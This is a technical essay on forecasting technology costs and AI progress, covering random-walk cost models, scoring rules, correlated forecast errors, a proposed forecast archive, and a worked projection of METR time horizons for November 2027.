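For the 21 countries that had reached Phase III by 2010, the wrong model's 80% intervals would contain about 15 outcomes after 20 years. A correct model's would be expected to contain 17, and chance could easily produce that difference. After 80 years, the wrong model's intervals would contain only half the outcomes.

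### The costs of 53 technologies

AI forecasters may learn more from the costs of other technologies, many of which have fallen by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies and tested a forecasting method on the 53 that had clearly improved. They model the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

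$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In a random walk, a shock shifts the level permanently, so the forecast starts from the latest value instead of from an ordinary trend line, which treats each departure from the trend as temporary.

A forecast *h* years ahead has two sources of error. The *h* shocks that occur in the meantime have a total variance of *hK*². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past yearly changes, and this estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. An error in the drift is multiplied by *h*, so it adds *h*²*K*²/*m*. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

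$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The table works this out for *m* = 10. The last two columns give the factor by which a forecaster has to divide and multiply the median to get the 80% interval, if the estimate of *K* is 0.15. (Because *K* is itself an estimate, they use a *t* distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal one.)

| Years ahead | Shocks (*h*) | Drift (*h*²/*m*) | Total | Factor with independent shocks | Factor with correlated shocks |
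|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

Uncertainty about the drift accounts for a third of the variance at five years, half at ten, and two-thirds at twenty. A short test mostly checks the size of the shocks, which is another reason it can't validate a long forecast.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went through each technology's history and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, using only the five most recent yearly changes each time. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The average squared error was about twice what the formula predicted, because good years for a technology tended to follow other good years. They therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

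$$n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well at nearly every horizon. The last column of the table uses this value in a formula that is only approximate for so few data points. Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the errors, so the agreement partly reflects that choice. But they had to fit 20 horizons with a single value, and it was possible that no value would fit well.

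They pooled the technologies because a single short series isn't enough to test whether a method's intervals are reliable. Each technology keeps its own drift and volatility, but dividing each error by the spread that the formula predicts puts the errors on the same scale. The pooled errors include the effects of lasting trend changes in several technologies. Longer windows gave better forecasts, up to the longest they reported (16 yearly changes), which suggests that the drifts were mostly stable. For METR's time horizons, by contrast, the most recent pace has been the better guide.

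Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 technologies using each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. This selection excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose. For decades, expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Including such cases would have made the test harder to pass.

The method gives usefully wide intervals for solar module prices. Modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, after their price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond's forecast gave a probability of about 5 percent that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With the same parameters, the median for 2030 is 15 cents a watt and the 80 percent interval runs from 4 to 56 cents.

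*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests whether production data improve such forecasts. It compares the random walk with a version of Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to its cumulative production. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. An AI forecaster who gets the same answer from a trend over time and a trend over cumulative compute should therefore not count them as independent confirmations.

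### AI prices and training costs

AI prices have fallen much faster than the costs of the 53 technologies in this data. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster improvement came with larger surprises. The fitted relationship was

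$$K = 0.02 - 0.76\mu$$

where μ is negative for a falling cost. A forecaster could use it to guess the volatility of an AI series that is too short to measure directly. For example, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed for a given capability has μ = −1.1 and *K* = 0.86. With a drift estimated from five yearly changes, the 80% interval for next year's efficiency gain would run from slightly below zero to tenfold. This is probably too wide, but it depends on extending the relationship beyond the data, and there is no similar technology to check it against.

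Prices at a fixed capability also fit the random walk poorly. The lowest price stays flat until someone releases a cheaper model, then drops suddenly, and it rarely rises. Normally distributed shocks would move it up about as often as down around its trend. Each price series also begins only when a model first reaches the chosen score, so most are just a few years long. Using monthly prices helps to estimate the volatility but not the drift, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values.

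Another difficulty is that the unit being priced can change. Farmer and Lafond note that televisions improved so much that a price per television doesn't measure the same thing over time. Holding the test score constant is meant to avoid this problem, but a cheap new model trained for that test may be worse at other work than an expensive model with the same score.

Training costs need a different method. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Costs rose because companies chose to spend more on each new model, even as the price of computation fell. A random walk with that drift would take a $60 million training run in 2023 to a median of about $380 billion in 2033, and it does not account for the possibility that companies will be unable to pay. A random walk is better suited to forecasting the number of operations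 a dollar buys. Forecasting total spending also requires estimating what revenue and investors can support.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Checking how often intervals contain the outcome does not reward a forecaster for making them narrow. A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. One proper rule for an interval from *l* to *u* is

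$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where α is the stated probability of an outcome outside the interval, and *d* is the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance costs as much as ten units of width.

Suppose one forecaster expects a price to halve between two and four times in a year, and another expects between one and six times. If it halves three times, the first scores 2 and the second scores 5. If it halves five times, the first scores 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 and the second still scores 5. If these were the only possible outcomes, the narrower interval would have the better (lower) average score if the price halved five times in less than 30 percent of cases. A forecaster also can't score well by giving an absurdly wide range four times out of five, because the width of each range is added to the score.

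*Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Keilman, 2020) applies rules of this kind to forecasts for France, the Netherlands and Norway, and notes that demographers have rarely used them. Scores are good for ranking forecasters but don't show what went wrong. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes several tools to diagnose errors. One records the probability each forecast gave to values below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near both ends if the forecasts were too narrow, and near one end if they were consistently too high or too low. In Farmer and Lafond's test, costs more than 11 years ahead tended to be higher than the forecasts, although few series were long enough to show this.

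### Why many forecasts can be few tests

A large number of scored forecasts may contain little independent evidence. With the five-change window, the 34 years of solar data produce 406 forecasts, but all of them depend on the same 33 yearly changes. Long series also carry more weight in the total, and American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made little difference. They also simulated thousands of artificial data sets with the same lengths and overlaps to see how much the results would vary by chance if their model were correct.

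The same problem affects AI forecasts. Suppose someone forecasts a benchmark score one year ahead, every month for two years. Each forecast's error comes from 12 months of surprises, and consecutive forecasts share 11 of those months. If the surprises are independent from month to month, the 24 forecasts give about as much information about the average error as 2.4 independent ones. Epoch AI's expanding-window comparison of trend curves also has overlapping forecasts, because it predicts six months ahead after each new observation.

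Forecasting more benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because the same new models move all of them. For *N* forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ with each other, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair count as about 1.8 independent benchmarks. Making the monthly forecasts for all ten would produce 240 forecasts, but these would count as only about four independent ones.

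This formula also applies to the UN's hold-out test of 159 countries. If success in any two countries were correlated at only 0.1, the test would be equivalent to one with about nine independent countries. The measured coverage of an 80% interval would then have a standard error of 13 percentage points instead of 3.

### An archive of dated forecasts

The National Research Council advised population forecasters to publish their past performance and to document their methods well enough for others to find the reasons for errors. Doing the same for AI forecasts would require a public archive, because they are scattered across papers, surveys and blog posts. Each entry would need a date that its author can't change. It would also need a full distribution, or at least several percentiles, because you can't tell from a single best guess whether the forecaster was overconfident.

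An entry would also have to define its quantity precisely enough that the definition still applies if measurement methods change. A benchmark forecast would need to specify the version of the test, the number of attempts and the tools a model may use. For a price, the entry would need to give the required score and explain how to count the cost of long chains of reasoning. The forecaster should state in advance what happens if the test's makers revise or retire the test.

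The archive should keep the data as they stood on the day of the forecast, and record both the first published outcome and any revisions. Otherwise a forecaster could appear right or wrong only because someone later revised the data. Comparing the forecast with a simple trend forecast made from the same data on the same day would show whether the forecaster's extra effort improved the forecast.

Forecasters would have to submit forecasts before knowing the results and leave them in the archive afterwards. If they could withdraw the bad ones, the archive would make forecasters look better calibrated than they are. Labelling forecasts that depend on the same models or the same companies' spending would help readers avoid counting one surprise as several independent errors.

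Even a complete archive would take years to become informative. Forecasters need about 40 independent outcomes to tell reliably whether their intervals contain the truth 80 percent of the time or only 60 percent. Quarter-ahead forecasts of a single series don't overlap, but they would take ten years to provide 40 outcomes. Adding series with different causes, such as chip deliveries and software prices, would shorten the wait. Forecasters can also test simple rules on past data now, as Farmer and Lafond did, provided they choose the series without looking at how those series turned out.

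## A one-year projection of AI time horizons, worked through

One forecast can combine possible changes of pace, measurement error and ordinary noise and still be simple enough to work out by hand. This example is a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR will report for a public model in November 2027. The weights are illustrative rather than estimated from data, and readers who disagree with them can redo the arithmetic with their own.

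### The starting point

METR's latest figures date from 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Extending that line for a year gives

$$27 \times 2^{12/3.6} \approx 272 \text{ hours}$$

or more than a month and a half of full-time work.

The starting figure of 27 hours is less certain than it looks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same update as showing that models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Starting from 40 hours instead of 27 would raise every horizon in the forecast by 48 percent. The 27-hour figure is also the highest of several noisy estimates, so it is more likely to be too high than too low, although the same will be true of the highest estimate in 2027.

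The pace is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Going from 5 to 27 hours in a year takes 2.4 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. METR changed its tasks twice in between, which may explain why this pace is slower than METR's estimate.

### Three possible paces

The forecast allows for three doubling times over the coming year.

| Doubling time | Weight | Doublings in a year | Horizon in November 2027 |
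|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.3 | 1.71 | 89 hours |
| 3.6 months | 0.6 | 3.33 | 272 hours |
| 2.4 months | 0.1 | 5.00 | 864 hours |

The seven-month pace is roughly the long-run trend. METR (2026) changed its tasks in January 2026 and found a long-run doubling time of 196 days with both the old and the new estimates. That is closer to six and a half months and would give 98 hours instead of 89. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about that update, predicted that progress would slow down again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. Companies can keep multiplying that share only while it is small.

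The 2.4-month pace is one and a half times as fast as the current one. It could happen if AI speeds up AI research further. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration.

The two alternatives have a combined weight of 0.4, close to the 43 percent chance of a new break within a year implied by two breaks in the past four years.

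The mean number of doublings is

$$0.3 \times 1.71 + 0.6 \times 3.33 + 0.1 \times 5.00 \approx 3.01$$

and the variance is

$$0.3\,(1.71-3.01)^2 + 0.6\,(3.33-3.01)^2 + 0.1\,(5.00-3.01)^2 \approx 0.96$$

The fast pace has only a tenth of the weight but accounts for 41 percent of this variance because it is so far from the mean. A forecaster who includes an extreme possibility should therefore think carefully about whether to give it a weight of 0.1 or 0.05.

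The calculation assumes that each pace holds for the whole year. If growth didn't slow to the seven-month pace until May 2027, the horizon would reach about 155 hours by November instead of 89. So the weights are best read as probabilities for the average pace over the year.

### Adding the errors

The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, as calculated earlier from METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Ordinary noise is assigned a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, which is a little under two months of progress at the current pace. It covers releases that are better or worse than the trend, and whether a company happens to release a strong model just before or just after the forecast date.

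If the three sources of uncertainty are independent, their variances add, and the total standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.96 + 0.93^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.44 \text{ doublings}$$

The table adds them one at a time, treating the total as normally distributed at each step.

| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share of total | 80% interval so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 0.96 | 46% | 91 to 521 hours |
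| Measurement error | 0.86 | 42% | 66 to 725 hours |
| Ordinary noise | 0.25 | 12% | 61 to 785 hours |

The median is 27 × 2^3.01, or about 218 hours. The 80% interval extends 1.28 × 1.44 = 1.85 doublings on either side, a factor of 3.6, so it runs from about a week and a half to almost five months of full-time work.

The naive line's forecast of 272 hours is well inside this interval. Adding the other parts changes the central forecast by only 20 percent. It mainly shows that a horizon of 100 or 600 hours would be unsurprising.

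### Is 0.93 the right measurement error?

Uncertainty about the pace contributes most to the interval, but measurement error contributes nearly as much, and the size of that error is a guess based on a model released in February 2026 and a task suite that METR has since changed. METR's interval for Opus 4.5, measured on the suite before that, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which implies a similar standard deviation of 0.89 doublings. But both suites had few tasks long enough to test those models, so the agreement is weak evidence about the error on the new suite.

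The November 2026 suite has longer tasks, which should make the best models' horizons easier to measure. But Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates, whereas METR had timed people on most tasks in the older suites. Replacing the estimates with measured times would take a lot of professionals' time, since four attempts at a single 218-hour task would add up to 872 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Models may also become too capable for the new suite to measure well during the year. METR has found that its results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solve more of the tasks.

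The forecast also counts measurement error only once, although METR measures both the starting horizon and the final one. If each measurement has standard deviation *s* and their errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the error in the measured growth is

$$2s^2(1-r)$$

This equals *s*² when *r* = 0.5, so counting the error once assumes a correlation of 0.5. That is plausible if METR uses the same tasks and human times for both measurements, because an overestimated human time raises both horizons. If METR replaces the tasks, the two errors could be nearly independent. The measurement variance would then double, and the 80% interval would widen to between 48 and 1,001 hours.

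### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. When the slow pace's weight rises by 0.2 to 0.5, the current pace's weight falls by 0.2.

| Assumption changed | Median | 80% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 218 hours | 61 to 785 hours | 13 |
| Slow pace has weight 0.5 | 174 hours | 45 to 668 hours | 15 |
| Fast pace left out, its weight moved to the current pace | 194 hours | 62 to 612 hours | 10 |
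| Measurement error halved | 218 hours | 75 to 631 hours | 8 |
| No measurement error | 218 hours | 82 to 580 hours | 7 |

Giving the slow pace more weight lowers the median by a fifth. It also makes the interval slightly wider in relative terms, because the fast pace is then further from the mean. Leaving out the fast pace barely changes the bottom of the interval but lowers the top by more than 170 hours.

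Halving the measurement error narrows the interval much more than either change to the weights, but it would be hard to do. If the error came entirely from having too few tasks, METR would need about four times as many. Even perfect measurement would leave a sevenfold range, because nobody knows how fast progress will be.

Applying the same method to the previous year, starting from Opus 4.5's 5 hours in November 2025, we get a median of 40 hours for November 2026 and an 80% interval of 11 to 145 hours. The reported 27 hours falls inside that interval. This is a weak test, because a thirteenfold range was likely to contain the result and the weights reflect what happened in 2026. A forecaster in November 2025 would probably have given the seven-month pace more weight.

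### What the normal approximation hides

The first interval in the table of errors, 91 to 521 hours, shows how a normal approximation can go wrong. When only the pace is uncertain, the possible outcomes are 89, 272 and 864 hours. The interval contains only the middle one, so its real probability is 60 percent instead of 80. Its median, 218 hours, is not a possible outcome.

Adding the errors largely removes this problem. Each pace then produces a spread of outcomes with a standard deviation of 1.06 doublings. Neighbouring paces are only about 1.6 doublings apart, so the spreads merge into a single hump. Calculating the percentiles of the mixture directly gives a median of 219 hours and an 80% interval of 60 to 785 hours, almost the same as the approximation.

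If measurements were accurate enough that only ordinary noise remained, the shape of the distribution would matter again. It would have a large peak near 272 hours, a smaller one near 89 hours and a slight bump near 864 hours. Horizons between the two main peaks would be less likely than the normal curve implies. Someone whose plans depend on whether progress slows should consider the peaks separately, because a median between them describes neither case well.

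Reducing the mixture to a single mean and standard deviation also discards the information needed to update the forecast. A forecaster who keeps the mixture can update the weights of the three paces using the formula given earlier for experts. Suppose METR reports 89 hours in November 2027, exactly the value expected at the slow pace. The slow pace's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.62, but the current pace still has a weight of 0.38, because measurement error could have produced the same result. One reading a year from now may therefore not settle whether progress slowed.

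Neither version accounts for the possibility that tasks of 100 to 1,000 hours are all about equally hard for AIs, like the 2-to-30-minute tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied. A modest gain in ability could then raise the measured horizon from 100 to 1,000 hours, and it would exceed the forecast even if the pace of underlying progress hadn't changed.

### How to score the forecast

The forecaster needs to set the terms of the forecast now. The quantity to forecast is the highest 50% time horizon that METR publishes for a public model, calculated by its standard method on the tasks with checkable answers in its November 2026 suite.

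The model must be public by 20 November 2027, and METR must publish the estimate by 31 January 2028. The later deadline allows time for evaluation, which METR says typically takes at least one to two weeks, though some estimates take much longer to appear. METR also skips some models, and its list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The forecast is therefore about METR's published record, which could be lower than the best public model's true horizon. If METR later corrects a mistake, the score uses the value published by the deadline, and a second score uses the corrected value.

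METR may be able to give only a lower limit for the best horizon, as it effectively did when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If it reports only that the best horizon is above 100 hours, the forecaster can't calculate how far the outcome was from the median, but can still score the 78 percent probability that the forecast gave to horizons above 100 hours.

This forecast allows for changes in the pace of growth, so it must be judged against the outcome even if growth stops because of a new law, a loss of funding or anything else. Pearl and colleagues, by contrast, made an exception for "cataclysmic" changes. This forecast is void only if METR publishes no usable estimate.

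The forecaster can still record separately whether the pace changed. One rule is to fit a line to the logarithms of the record horizons from November 2026 to November 2027 and set the boundaries halfway between the three paces, measured in doublings a year. A doubling time longer than 4.8 months then counts as a slowdown, and one shorter than 2.9 months as an acceleration. With five record models spaced three months apart and independent errors of half a doubling in each, the fitted pace has a standard error of 0.63 doublings a year. Even if the true doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, a forecaster using this rule would record a slowdown or acceleration about one time in five. Errors as large as those for Opus 4.6 would make the rule even less reliable.

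METR may well replace the suite before the forecast is scored. It released version 1.1 at the end of January 2026, and METR (2026) already described that suite as nearly saturated in a progress report for February. If METR replaces the November 2026 suite but still runs the best model on it, the forecaster uses the result from the old suite. Otherwise, if METR has tested at least five models on both suites, the forecaster can subtract those models' average difference between suites, in doublings, from the new result. With fewer than five, the forecaster scores the unadjusted result against the wider interval of 48 to 1,001 hours.

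A change of unit is harder to handle. Cotra mentions a METR colleague's proposal to measure tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A task that takes one person a month might take a team a week. There is no fixed conversion between the two measures, so a result reported only in team time would void the forecast.

The forecaster can check whether the extra parts were worth adding by comparing the mixture with the naive line. For a fair comparison, the line must include the same measurement error and noise, which give it an 80% interval of 106 to 695 hours. The table gives the interval score introduced earlier, in doublings. Lower scores are better.

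| Horizon reported | Naive line with errors | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 89 hours | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 272 hours | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 864 hours | 5.8 | 5.1 |

The naive line does better than the mixture if the current pace continues and the measurements are good, and worse if the result falls on either of the other two paths.
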